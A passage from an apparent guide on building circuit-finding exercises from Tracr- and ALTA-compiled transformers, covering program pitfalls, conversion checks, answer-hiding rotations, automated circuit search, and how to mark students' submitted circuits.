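Lindner and colleagues print `<=` instead of `<` in the first line of this program, although their text describes counting smaller tokens. With `<=`, every token also counts itself, and the targets become 3, 1, 2. Positions start from 0, so no token has target 0, and target 3 matches no position. The output is a default value at position 0, followed by 1 and 2. An instructor who copies the printed program should change `<=` to `<`.

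Even with the correct sign, duplicates cause errors. In the sequence 2, 1, 2, both 2s have the target 1, so position 1 correctly outputs 2 but position 2 has no token to read. Lindner and colleagues also provide a longer program that breaks ties in favour of the earlier token by adding a small multiple of each token's position to its value before sorting. This addition needs an MLP before the first comparison, so that network's first attention layer is idle.

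### What Tracr cannot compile

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper but had to rewrite a few, partly because Tracr does not let programs combine selectors freely with "and" and "or".

Consider the last letter of "abca", and two selectors that pick positions with the same letter and position 0. The same-letter selector picks both a's, and the other picks only the first a. A natural way to combine them in one head is to add their score matrices, which gives these totals:

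| Position | a | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Summing the scores works for "and". Only the first a scores 200, and the BOS score of 150 is higher than that of any position satisfying just one condition. For "or", each a should get half the attention, but softmax depends on the differences between scores, and a difference of 100 gives practically all the attention to the first a. Reducing the scale would make the attention on the two a's more equal, but it would also give some attention to unselected positions.

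Lindner and colleagues prove that no other score matrix solves this in general when the two selectors compare different variables. If one selector picks every position in a row, all the scores in that row must be equal, regardless of how the other selector's keys and queries match. The scores therefore can't depend on this match in rows where the first selector picks nothing. The proof doesn't cover some special cases, such as comparisons that split into one condition on the key and another on the query.

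Even "and" can cause problems in longer expressions, because its result is correct only after the softmax and cannot be used as a score matrix in another combination. vlad m, one of the developers, wrote in an online discussion of the release that the sum handles any number of selectors joined by "and" but probably not every mix of "and" and "or". The team left the feature out of the first version because they did not seem to need it.

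A program that needs a combined selector can be rewritten in two ways. If both selectors compare the same variables, a single comparison can express the whole condition. Otherwise, the programmer can create a variable that holds pairs of values and compare the pairs. With four letters and five positions, this variable takes 20 dimensions, while the two separate variables take 9, and computing it requires an extra MLP. Lindner and colleagues decided against automating this, partly because each selector would no longer correspond to exactly one head. That correspondence is worth keeping in a circuit-finding exercise because it makes the answer key easy to read off the program.

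Programmers also have to declare whether each variable is one-hot or numerical. One-hot is the default, and `tokens`, `indices` and everything that a selector compares must be one-hot. An `aggregate` must have the same encoding for its input and output. A numerical `aggregate` can only average variables whose values are 0 and 1. A one-hot `aggregate` can only copy values, because averaging the one-hot vectors for 1 and 3 gives half of each vector instead of the vector for 2.

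The compiler rejects most unsupported programs, but it accepts this last kind and produces a network that gives wrong answers without warning. Tracr's `validate` function can catch the error if the user gives it a sample input on which the problem occurs, so a check on one convenient input may miss it.

Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector at each position according to its contents. With it, the number in `is_x` would change whenever unrelated dimensions changed.

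Finally, attention in Tracr works in both directions unless the user sets `causal=True`, whereas positions in ordinary language models can attend only to themselves and earlier positions. With that setting, `frac_prevs` no longer needs its selector to exclude later positions, because the network already does. The usual program for `length` gives 1, 2, 3 on a three-letter input instead of 3, 3, 3, because each position can count only the letters up to and including its own. Programs that use later letters, such as reversal, would also have to change.

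### Checks before class

An error in the compiled network would make the answer key wrong, so the instructor should test the network thoroughly before students see it. In a small exercise, the instructor can test every input, not just a sample as Thurnherr and Scheurer did. Four letters and lengths from 1 to 5 give 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 inputs. For `sort_unique` with the numbers 1 to 3 and lengths up to 3, only 15 of the 39 inputs have no duplicates. The instructor should exclude the other 24 from both the tests and the exercise, or students will spend time explaining behaviour the program was never meant to have.

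Thurnherr and Scheurer's comparison with an ordinary Python function is still necessary, because comparing the network with the program alone reveals compilation errors but not mistakes in the program. If `sort_unique` contained a wrong sign, for example, the network would give the same wrong answers as the program. Numerical answers will not match exactly, and Tracr's own tests allow a relative error of 0.5 per cent.

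Next, the instructor can inspect the model's internal values. `out.residuals` contains the residual stream after every layer, `out.layer_outputs` contains what each layer added, and `out.attn_logits` contains the attention scores before the softmax. For `frac_prevs`, the instructor can compare these with the table above and confirm that the two idle layers add only zeros. DeepMind also supplies a notebook that draws the stream as a grid, with a named row for every dimension. The grids are useful for the instructor, but showing students the names would reveal much of the answer.

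Most circuit-finding exercises also need the network in other software. DeepMind describes its Haiku model as a kind of documentation in code, and expects users to write their own converter. A common destination is TransformerLens, a library built on PyTorch that lets users read and replace activations while a network runs. The converter copies the embedding tables and the weights of every head and MLP, and it has to reproduce several settings:

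- no layer normalisation, and ReLU as the nonlinear step in the MLPs;
- attention in both directions, unless the instructor compiled a causal model;
- an extra row in the position table for the BOS token, which has no position number in RASP;
- the division of attention scores by the square root of the key size;
- an output step that reads only the dimensions of the program's output variable.

After the conversion, the instructor should rerun all the inputs and compare the two versions' activations as well as their outputs, because some mistakes do not affect the outputs. For example, if the converter leaves out the division by the square root, all the attention scores become larger. The answers stay the same because the selected positions were already getting practically all the attention, but a student who examines the scores will find the wrong numbers.

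If a converter wrongly prevents positions from reading later ones, the mistake is also hard to notice with `frac_prevs`, which never reads later positions. Reversal exposes it immediately, so a new converter is worth testing on at least one program that reads in both directions, even if the exercise uses a different program.

### ALTA and programs with loops

Tracr gives every operation its own place in the network, so a procedure that repeats a step many times needs many layers. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced another language and compiler, designed for programs that repeat the same step. An ALTA program consists of a list of variables, a list of attention heads and one function for the MLP. The compiled transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so each layer is one pass through the loop. ALTA can also compile to a Universal Transformer, whose number of layers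 depends on the input. The value of a variable specified in the program signals that a position has finished.

Shaw and colleagues' parity program shows how this works. Each position has a parity, which starts as its own digit, and a marker for whether it is done. At the start only position 0 is done. In every layer, each position reads both variables from its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position itself is not, it combines the two parities, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, and marks itself as done. For the input 1, 0, 1:

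| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position ends with 0, because the input contains an even number of 1s. An input of length n takes n − 1 layers, but the rule is the same for any length. The RASP program for parity needs no loop, because a single elementwise operation turns the count of 1s into the answer.

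ALTA's MLPs are also smaller in some cases. Tracr needs a hidden unit for every combination of input values, while ALTA uses one for each rule, such as "if this position is not done, its neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1 and its own is 0, set parity to 1". A rule includes only the variables it depends on, and a variable keeps its value when no rule applies. Suppose a program has to recognise 1,000 particular five-letter words, with each letter in its own variable. Covering every combination would take 26⁵ hidden units, or almost 12 million, but 1,000 rules would be enough.

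ALTA's selectors are also yes/no tables, and they can only test whether a key equals a query or belongs to a set. They can still produce any pattern of selected positions, because an earlier MLP can prepare the sets. ALTA has limited support for arithmetic with real numbers, cannot represent probabilities over outputs, and leaves out layer normalisation. It handles one error more safely than Tracr. If a head selects several positions when copying a one-hot value, ALTA's interpreter marks the result as undefined and raises an error if a later step uses it.

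Shaw and colleagues built ALTA to study what transformers can express and what they learn. They wrote programs for parity, addition and SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar commands. These programs prove by construction that there are weights with which a transformer can solve each task without writing out intermediate steps as text, but they do not show that training would find those weights.

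Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on the intermediate values from a program's run, not just on its answers. In some cases this was enough for the network to learn the algorithm, but in others it still failed, which can point to a limitation of the architecture, such as how it encodes positions.

They also proved that if part of a program makes no difference to the answers on the training set, some weights in the compiled network can change freely without affecting those answers. For example, if no training input has more than one 1, the parity program never uses its rule that combines 1 and 1 into 0. That training set would not determine the weights for this rule, even if the training included the intermediate values.

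A first circuit-finding exercise is easier to grade with Tracr, because its components are separate. An ALTA network repeats the same heads and MLP in every layer, and in the parity example each layer changes only one position. An instructor using one would first have to decide whether the same head in two layers counts as one component or two.

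## Setting a circuit-finding exercise on a compiled model

Once the compiled network has passed its checks, the instructor can give it to students without the program. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine researchers already use to investigate trained networks. They choose a behaviour, a dataset that produces it and a way to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then they repeatedly replace activations to eliminate every part that the behaviour doesn't need. Students can follow the same routine, writing down their predictions before each experiment and receiving the program at the end.

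### A protocol for the class

1. Students receive the network, its alphabet and the permitted input lengths. They run it on inputs of their choice and write down a rule for what it computes.
2. They try to break the rule with unusual inputs, such as a single letter or one letter repeated.
3. They write a hypothesis that gives every component a job or calls it idle.
4. They choose a base input and a source input, and write down the exact output they expect after each replacement.
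5. They run the replacements. If a prediction fails, they revise the hypothesis and test it on new inputs.
6. They draw the circuit and label each edge with the information it carries.
7. The instructor shows them the program, and they match each component to a line of code.

Students write down their predictions first because almost any result seems reasonable once they have seen it. Predicting exact values makes the test stricter, since many wrong hypotheses correctly imply that the output will change, but few give the right four fractions.

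The instructions should say what counts as a component and which replacement to use, since the correct circuit can depend on the replacement.

### Working through `frac_prevs`

Suppose students have worked out that the network returns the fraction of x's so far. A student used to ordinary programming might guess that a head counts the x's and the last MLP layer divides by the position. Another might guess that the second head reads the letters directly from the input. The table shows what happens on the base input "xacx", whose correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, when each component takes its activation from the source "accx".

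| Component replaced | Output | Hypothesis ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The first head collects letters for later layers |
| First MLP layer | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | The second head reads letters directly from the input |
| Second head | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | The answer reaches the output by another route |
| Second MLP layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | The last layer divides a count by the position |

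The middle two rows show 0, 0, 0, 1/4, which is exactly the right answer for "accx". If any information about the original letters had bypassed the replaced component, the output would have been a mixture of the two answers. One pair of inputs could still be misleading. But there are only 256 four-letter inputs, and the network is small enough for students to test all 65,536 pairs.

These replacements don't show what the first MLP layer passes on. It could pass on the identity of every letter, and the second head could ignore everything except x. To find out, students have to look at the activation itself, which is the same for "a", "b" and "c".

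Students can also misread attention patterns. The idle first head's weights are all zero, so its attention scores are all equal and it attends evenly to the whole input. A student who looks only at this pattern might conclude that the head computes an average, but it adds nothing to the residual stream.

To draw the edges, students replace what one component receives from another and leave everything else alone. The second head's input is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the first head and first MLP layer, so the software can swap one term of that sum for this head only. Replacing the value sent from the first MLP layer to the second head gives 0, 0, 0, 1/4 again, but replacing the value that layer sends directly to the output changes nothing.

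The edge from the input to the second head is harder to find. It carries the positions, and three replacements give three different results:

| Replacement on the edge from input to second head | Output for "xacx" |
|---|---|
| Interchange with "accx" | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Positions in reverse order | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 |
| Zeros | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 |

The interchange has no effect because "accx" has the same positions as "xacx". With the positions reversed, each row selects its own letter and all later ones, so the network computes the fraction of x's from that letter to the end. With zeros, all positions are identical, so the head averages over all five tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token.

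Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) use this edge in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* to argue that a circuit can't be defined independently of the replacement. The edge belongs in the circuit if the task includes finding the positions, but not if the task is only to process the letters. The program is the same either way, so the instructor has to decide which task to set.

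### Hiding the answer

The instructor should hand over only the converted weights, without Tracr's dimension names and under a neutral file name.

Even after the names are removed, each variable still lies along its own axis, so a student could solve the exercise by printing the stream, without replacing anything. For "xacx", one dimension holds 1, 0, 0, 1 and another holds the answer. Lindner and colleagues note that this alignment makes compiled models unrealistically easy to read, and suggest rotating the stream.

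A rotation mixes the dimensions without losing information. Take just the two computed variables at the last letter of "xacx", where the indicator is 1 and the fraction is 1/2. The stream there is h = (1, 0.5). Now multiply it by the rotation

R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The result is

Rh = (0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = (0.2, 1.1)

Neither number equals the indicator or the fraction, but a component can still recover both by reading along the rotated axes. Reading along (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, the indicator, and reading along (−0.8, 0.6) gives −0.16 + 0.66 = 0.5, the fraction.

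The general rule follows from the fact that RᵀR is the identity matrix, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R. If a component reads the stream through a matrix M, replace M with MRᵀ. The component then computes

MRᵀ(Rh) = Mh

so its attention scores and hidden units receive the same numbers as before. If a component writes a vector w, make it write Rw. The stream is a sum, and Rh + Rw = R(h + w), so it remains the rotated version of the original at every layer. The starting vectors also need multiplying by R, and the output step reads through Rᵀ. All three kinds of replacement give the same results as before, so the answer key doesn't change.

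Standard layer normalisation would break this, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the choice of axes. Normalising (1, 0.5) gives (1, −1), which rotates to (1.4, 0.2), but normalising the rotated stream (0.2, 1.1) gives (−1, 1). Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, so the instructor can choose any random rotation of all 14 dimensions, then rerun all the inputs to catch mistakes.

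A rotation leaves the hidden units of the MLP layers readable because these layers set negative numbers to zero in each unit separately. The instructor can reorder the units but can't mix them. Lindner and colleagues describe compression into fewer dimensions as a more thorough disguise, but it can make the answer key inaccurate, as it did for their sorting network.

### Adding wrong answers

Even in a rotated network, idle layers add exactly zero. A student who marks every component whose output is ever nonzero in `frac_prevs` will find the first MLP layer and the second head. This is the correct answer, so the student would get full marks for components without making a single replacement. Most unmodified Tracr networks have this problem because the compiler builds only what the program needs. A good exercise therefore needs components that are active but don't affect the output.

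The decoy has to feed into the output without affecting it, because Tracr compiles only what leads to the output and would leave out an unused line. An instructor can easily adapt the `pair_balance` program, which subtracts one running fraction from another. In the adapted version, the first fraction counts x's, the second counts c's, and the last step changes from "first minus second" to "first plus zero times second". For "xacx", the decoy head writes 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, and the output stays the same when students replace these values.

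This decoy is especially useful because both heads attend to all positions up to the current one. Their attention patterns are identical, so students can't use them to tell the heads apart. Three of the new network's four active components belong to the circuit: the first MLP layer, the head that averages x's and the second MLP layer. The first MLP layer also computes the indicator for c, so its edge to the decoy head carries real information, but that edge isn't part of the circuit.

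Instructors comfortable with editing weights can add decoys after compilation. They widen the stream by a few dimensions, add a head that copies something plausible into them, such as the previous letter, and make sure nothing reads those dimensions. They should do this before the rotation, because the rotation hides that the new dimensions are separate. Gupta and colleagues get a similar effect in their trained networks. They use up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, and keep some of them outside the circuit.

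### An automated search as a second student

Students can compare their circuit with one found by software. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, automates the repeated replacements in the research routine. On a task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It works as follows:

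1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit, and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, taking one component at a time.
3. For each edge into that component, replace its activation and measure how far the output is from the full network's output.
4. If the replacement increases this distance by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
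5. When no components remain, return the edges that are left.

In symbols, ACDC removes an edge if

D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ

where H is the current candidate circuit and D is the average distance between its output and the full network's. All edges removed earlier stay replaced, so the order of the tests can affect the result. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Suppose D is the mean squared error on `frac_prevs`, with "xacx" as the base input and "accx" as the source. An interchange intervention on the edge from the second head to the output raises D from 0 to 0.36, so ACDC keeps that edge at any threshold below 0.36. An interchange on the edge from the input to the second head leaves D unchanged, so ACDC removes it. Replacing that edge's value with zeros instead raises D by 0.096. At a threshold of τ = 0.05, ACDC therefore returns three edges with interchange interventions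 and all four with zeros.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this program, which they call `tracr-xproportion`, and on a three-layer network that reverses lists. They divide each head into queries, keys and values, so their answer keys have 10 and 15 edges respectively. They also tested head importance scoring, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and subnetwork probing, which uses training to find the components it can switch off.

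They ran each method at many settings and summarised how well it separated circuit edges from the rest as a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Fraction of x's, interchange | Reversal, interchange | Fraction of x's, zeros | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |

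ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with interchange interventions. Random guessing would normally score about 0.5, but Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between settings pessimistically, so a score of 0.200 doesn't mean ACDC did worse than guessing. Their main text says ACDC beat both other methods on reversal, which is true with zeros but not with interchange interventions.

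Miller and colleagues attribute the low scores to the answer key, which includes edges that carry only positions. An interchange between inputs of equal length can't reveal those edges. They adapted the other two methods to work on edges and removed the undetectable edges from the key. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly with interchange interventions. But Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the positions in the source inputs to avoid this problem, which should have made the edges detectable. The rerun is still good evidence that the search methods could find the circuits.

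Later methods also do well on Tracr networks. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) recovers the same two circuits perfectly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports recovering every neuron in the circuits of four compiled programs: copy, echo, reverse and swap. Perfect scores are common enough that these networks are little help in deciding which method is best, but they also mean that a search method can reliably solve the same exercise as the students. A useful assignment is to run ACDC once with each replacement and explain why the two circuits differ. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library supports all three replacements and works with TransformerLens.

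### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests, which is slow on large models. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Its score for an edge is

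|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|

where e is the edge's activation on the base input, e′ is its activation on the source, and L is the measure of performance. The gradient ∂L/∂e describes how L responds to a tiny change in e, and the formula assumes that it responds at the same rate all the way to e′. The method averages the scores over many pairs of inputs and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. It matched published circuits better than ACDC on two of three language-model tasks, even though its estimates agreed only weakly with the true effects of replacement on the task where Syed and colleagues checked (R² = 0.27). They suggest using it first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain.

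The straight-line assumption can fail badly on compiled networks. In `sort_unique`, the second head gives its chosen token a score of 100 and everything else 50 or less. A tiny change in `target_pos` hardly affects the attention, so the gradient and the edge's score are almost zero, even though replacing `target_pos` would reorder the output. Every gradient is also zero if L is the squared distance from the network's own output, because L is then at its minimum before any replacement. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between e′ and e, which can pick up effects that a single point misses. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in CircuitKIT, their library of thirteen search methods (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

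### Choosing programs from easy to hard

The order below reflects how hard each circuit is to find, based on its number of operations, how recognisable its intermediate values are, and whether simple replacements reveal those values.

| Program | What students have to find | Why it is harder than the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Is each word's length odd or even? | One MLP layer | A first exercise, for learning the software |
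| `frac_prevs` | An MLP layer followed by a head | Information moves between positions |
| `pair_balance` | Two parallel heads, then a subtraction | Neither head's output is the answer |
| Histogram | A head followed by an MLP layer | The head writes an unfamiliar quantity, 1/(1 + count) |
| `sort_unique` | Two heads in sequence | The first head's result determines where the second one reads |
| Reversal | A length, a mirror position and a copying head | Sources of equal length hide most of the circuit |

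The first program comes from InterpBench, which has many other tasks that need only one MLP layer. In the histogram program, the head writes 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 for "hello", and students have to work out why each "l" gets 1/3 when no letter appears three times.

Reversal comes last even though students will guess what it does within a minute. Inputs of the same length have the same mirror positions, so an interchange between them makes the components that compute the length and the mirror positions look idle. Students need a source input that differs in length from the base. Suppose the base is "abc", and the component that computes the mirror positions takes its first three values from a run on "abcd", which are 3, 2, 1 instead of 2, 1, 0. The first position then has no matching letter and returns the default value, while the other two return "c" and "b".

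Decoys and rotation make any of these programs harder and are best introduced one at a time. After solving the plain `frac_prevs`, a class can repeat it with the decoy head. Students who relied on attention patterns the first time will then have to run the replacements.

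## Marking the circuit a student submits

Each student hands in a list of components and edges. The network was compiled from a program, so the instructor can mark this list against a key. The key takes some care to write, and a circuit that differs from it may still be correct.

### Writing the key

One example is a small network that marks every letter that repeats the one before it. For "aabb", the output is 1, 0, 1, with no value for the first letter because nothing comes before it. The first line of the program copies the previous letter to each position, and the second compares it with the current letter. Tracr turns the first line into an attention head, A, and the second into an MLP layer. The instructor then edits the weights to add two decoy heads in the same layer as A. Head B copies the current letter and head C copies the next one, both into dimensions that nothing reads.

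The key includes head A and the MLP layer because each carries out a line of the program. To find the edges, the instructor checks where each line gets its variables. Head A needs the letters and positions from the input. The MLP layer needs the previous letter from head A and the current letter from the input, and the output needs the result from the MLP layer. This gives four true edges out of twelve possible ones. Of the possible edges, five start at the input, two at each of the three heads, and one at the MLP layer.

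It is better to score only the edges between active components, and to ask students to name the idle ones in a separate question. Including edges to and from idle components makes a student's mistakes look smaller. In the letter-counting network `frac_prevs`, nine of the fifteen possible edges start or end at one of the two idle components. Of the other six, four are true and two are false. A student who submits the four true edges and one false edge, from the first MLP layer to the output, has wrongly included 1 of 2 false edges (50 per cent) if only active components count, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) if idle ones count too. Edges to and from decoys should stay in the score, because the exercise tests whether students can rule them out.

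### Checking the key with node effect

The instructor can check the list of components by experiment. Gupta and colleagues define the node effect of a component V as the share of interchange interventions that change the network's answer:

effect(V) = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[M(b, with V taken from s) ≠ y_b]

Here b is the base input, s is the source, y_b is the correct answer for b, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. A numerical output counts as changed if it differs by 0.05 or more.

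Even an essential component can have a node effect below 100 per cent. In 10,000 of the 65,536 pairs of four-letter inputs to `frac_prevs`, both inputs have their x's in the same places, so swapping the indicator changes nothing. The first MLP layer and the second head therefore each have an effect of 55,536/65,536, or 85 per cent. Idle components and decoys have an effect of exactly 0. The 0.05 rule works for short inputs but fails on long ones, because changing only the 21st letter shifts the answer by at most 1/21, or 0.048.

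When a network outputs probabilities, a replacement can make the right answer less likely without changing which answer comes first. For these networks Gupta and colleagues also measure

(D_replaced − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

where each D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer for b. The three values come from the run with the replacement, the ordinary run on b and the ordinary run on s. A result of 0 means that the replacement did no damage, and 1 means that it did as much damage as running the network on the wrong input.

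The results of these checks depend on what replaces a component's output. In the InterpBench networks, which are trained to implement a planted circuit, components outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation but had some under zero ablation. One likely reason is that such a component adds the same vector on every input, which interchange and mean ablation leave in place but zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result might also mean that the planted circuits are not entirely the true ones. The answer key should therefore assume the replacement named in the instructions.

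### Why a list of components is not a list of edges

An instructor cannot derive all the edges from the component key alone. In the repeated-letter network, the key contains head A and the MLP layer. There are six possible edges among these two components, the input and the output, and four of them are true. The key doesn't show whether the MLP layer gets the current letter from the input, which is the detail students are most likely to miss.

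Geng and colleagues had this problem with InterpBench, whose own evaluation keeps or replaces whole components. When it keeps a component, every later component in the circuit receives that component's real output. An edge-based test that keeps only the edges listed in the benchmark removes some of those inputs. To reproduce the original behaviour, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, which increased the number of edges from 30 to 587 for one network. The converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals at every position tested.

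It would be a poor marking key, though. In the repeated-letter network, the same rule keeps eight edges: all five from the input, both from head A, and the one from the MLP layer. A student who submitted exactly the four true edges would be marked as having found only half. The instructor should write the edge key from the program instead.

### Scoring one submission

Suppose a student works out that the MLP layer compares the current letter with the previous one, but thinks that head B supplies the current letter. The student submits five edges, and three are right:

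| Edge | In the key | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Input to head A | yes | yes |
| Head A to MLP layer | yes | yes |
| MLP layer to output | yes | yes |
| Input to MLP layer | yes | no |
| Input to head B | no | yes |
| Head B to MLP layer | no | yes |
| The other six edges | no | no |

The true positive rate is the share of true edges that the student found, and the false positive rate is the share of false edges that the student included:

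TPR = 3/4 = 75 per cent

FPR = 2/8 = 25 per cent

Precision, the share of submitted edges that are right, is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

A student choosing at random would do this well about 15 per cent of the time, because 120 of the 792 ways to choose five edges from twelve include at least three of the true ones. In a network this small, the instructor should therefore ask students to explain why they chose each edge as well as list them.

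If students rank all twelve edges from most to least certain, the instructor can score the whole ranking. Plotting TPR against FPR after each edge in the ranking gives the ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the true edges are in places 1, 2, 4 and 7. They rank above 8, 8, 7 and 5 of the eight false edges, so the area is 28/32, or 0.875.

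An unranked list gives a single point on the ROC plot. Joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives an area under the curve of (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is 0.75 for this student. Submitting all twelve edges gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 InterpBench networks by area under the curve. They found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which earlier tests on a few tasks had not shown.

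The area under the ROC curve can be misleading when true edges are rare. Suppose a network has 32,000 edges, 68 of them true, and a method finds all 68 along with 1 per cent of the false ones. The area is 0.995, but the method has included about 319 wrong edges, so its precision is only 18 per cent. Marking a large circuit therefore requires both the area and the precision.

### Marking by faithfulness instead

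An ordinary trained network comes without a key, so the instructor can mark a circuit only by its faithfulness.

This gives the same submission a very different mark. The student left out the edge from the input to the MLP layer, so that layer now gets its current letters from the source. With "aabb" as the base and "abab" as the source, it compares the previous letters a, a, b with the current letters b, a, b. The output is 0, 1, 1 instead of 1, 0, 1. If the network uses only the letters a and b, the missing edge makes the circuit right only half the time over all pairs of inputs, which is no better than guessing. The two wrong edges don't lower the mark, and a student who submitted all twelve edges would get a perfect score.

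The score also depends on which edges the software keeps when it tests the circuit. If a component sends at least one submitted edge, some evaluations keep all of its outgoing edges. Here, that would keep ten of the twelve edges, including the one the student missed, and the circuit would score 100 per cent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared this method with keeping only the circuit's own edges, using circuits from five language models, and found that the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An instructor who asks for edges should keep only the edges submitted.

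### When the worse circuit scores higher

An instructor could try to control for padding by comparing only circuits of equal size. Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful circuit is then the better one. They used ten InterpBench networks, whose circuits had 72 to 587 edges after conversion, and four tasks for which other researchers had already published circuits in ordinary language models. In those four tasks, the model completes a sentence with the right name, a range of years with a later year, a piece of Python documentation, or an acronym.

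The test circuits were the known or published circuit and altered versions of the same size, made by replacing some of its parts with parts from outside it. Some versions had a single swap, and others replaced up to 75 per cent of the circuit. Each circuit received two scores. The first, F, measures faithfulness on one set of inputs as the negative of the average KL divergence between the full network's probabilities and the circuit's. The second, Q, is the share of answers on a separate set of inputs that match the full network's answers. For the year task, Q is instead the share of answers that are later than the starting year. Q always uses interchange interventions, while F uses interchange, mean or zero ablation.

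Let B be the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q. They call the pair misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

A circuit can have a lower average divergence from the full network than another circuit and still get more answers wrong. Suppose the full network is almost certain of the right answer on ten inputs. Circuit B gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time. Circuit W gives it 0.99 on nine inputs and 0.1 on the tenth. B is right on all ten and W on nine, but the average divergence is 0.51 for B and 0.24 for W, so W looks more faithful.

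The table shows how often pairs of circuits were misranked, both for altered circuits and for circuits found by four automated search methods. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness in a misranked pair.

| Circuits compared | Interchange | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered circuits, all 14 tasks | 3.7% (2.9) | 8.3% (7.4) | 33.0% (28.8) |
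| Search results, 4 language-model tasks | 18.0% (1.4) | 27.6% (2.3) | 41.2% (5.6) |
| Search results, 10 InterpBench networks | 8.7% (0.2) | 12.0% (0.7) | 28.9% (2.3) |

The rates for altered circuits varied widely between tasks, from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent with interchange and from 8.4 to 70.2 per cent with zeros. On the language-model tasks, the rate with interchange was between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent for each of the four search methods. Two other ways of calculating faithfulness, based on the gap between right and wrong answers, did not solve the problem.

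The largest average loss came from comparing altered circuits with the planted one. On one InterpBench network with zero ablation, 71.7 per cent of the altered circuits scored higher than the planted circuit even though their Q was lower, by 61.29 points on average. An instructor who marked by that score would reward students for circuits that barely work.

Interchange interventions did much better than zeros. Across the ten InterpBench networks, an altered circuit with a lower Q beat the planted one in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and its Q was always less than 5 points lower. With zeros, this happened in 539 comparisons, and in 364 of those the altered circuit's Q was at least 5 points lower. Q is itself calculated with interchange interventions, but that can't easily explain a loss of 61 points.

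Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements were partly to blame. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, so replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the components work. To test this, they chose 100 pairs from the search results that were misranked on both sets of inputs and had a gap in Q of at least half a point. They then restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some choice of signals gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of inputs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

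This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to misranking, but 96 per cent is not an estimate of the share of misrankings they cause. The pairs were not a random sample, and the study allowed up to 50 attempts to repair each one. It also had no control experiment to show how often similar changes would reverse a correct ranking.

Instructors who have a key should therefore not grade by faithfulness alone. On an ordinary network, a low score under interchange is a reason to ask what the student left out, and a high score is evidence that the circuit can produce the right answers. Even a perfect Q would show only that the answers match. Small differences between students' scores should not affect their grades. If the instructor compares scores, the circuits should be the same size, and the ranking should hold under more than one replacement.

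### Whether there is only one right answer

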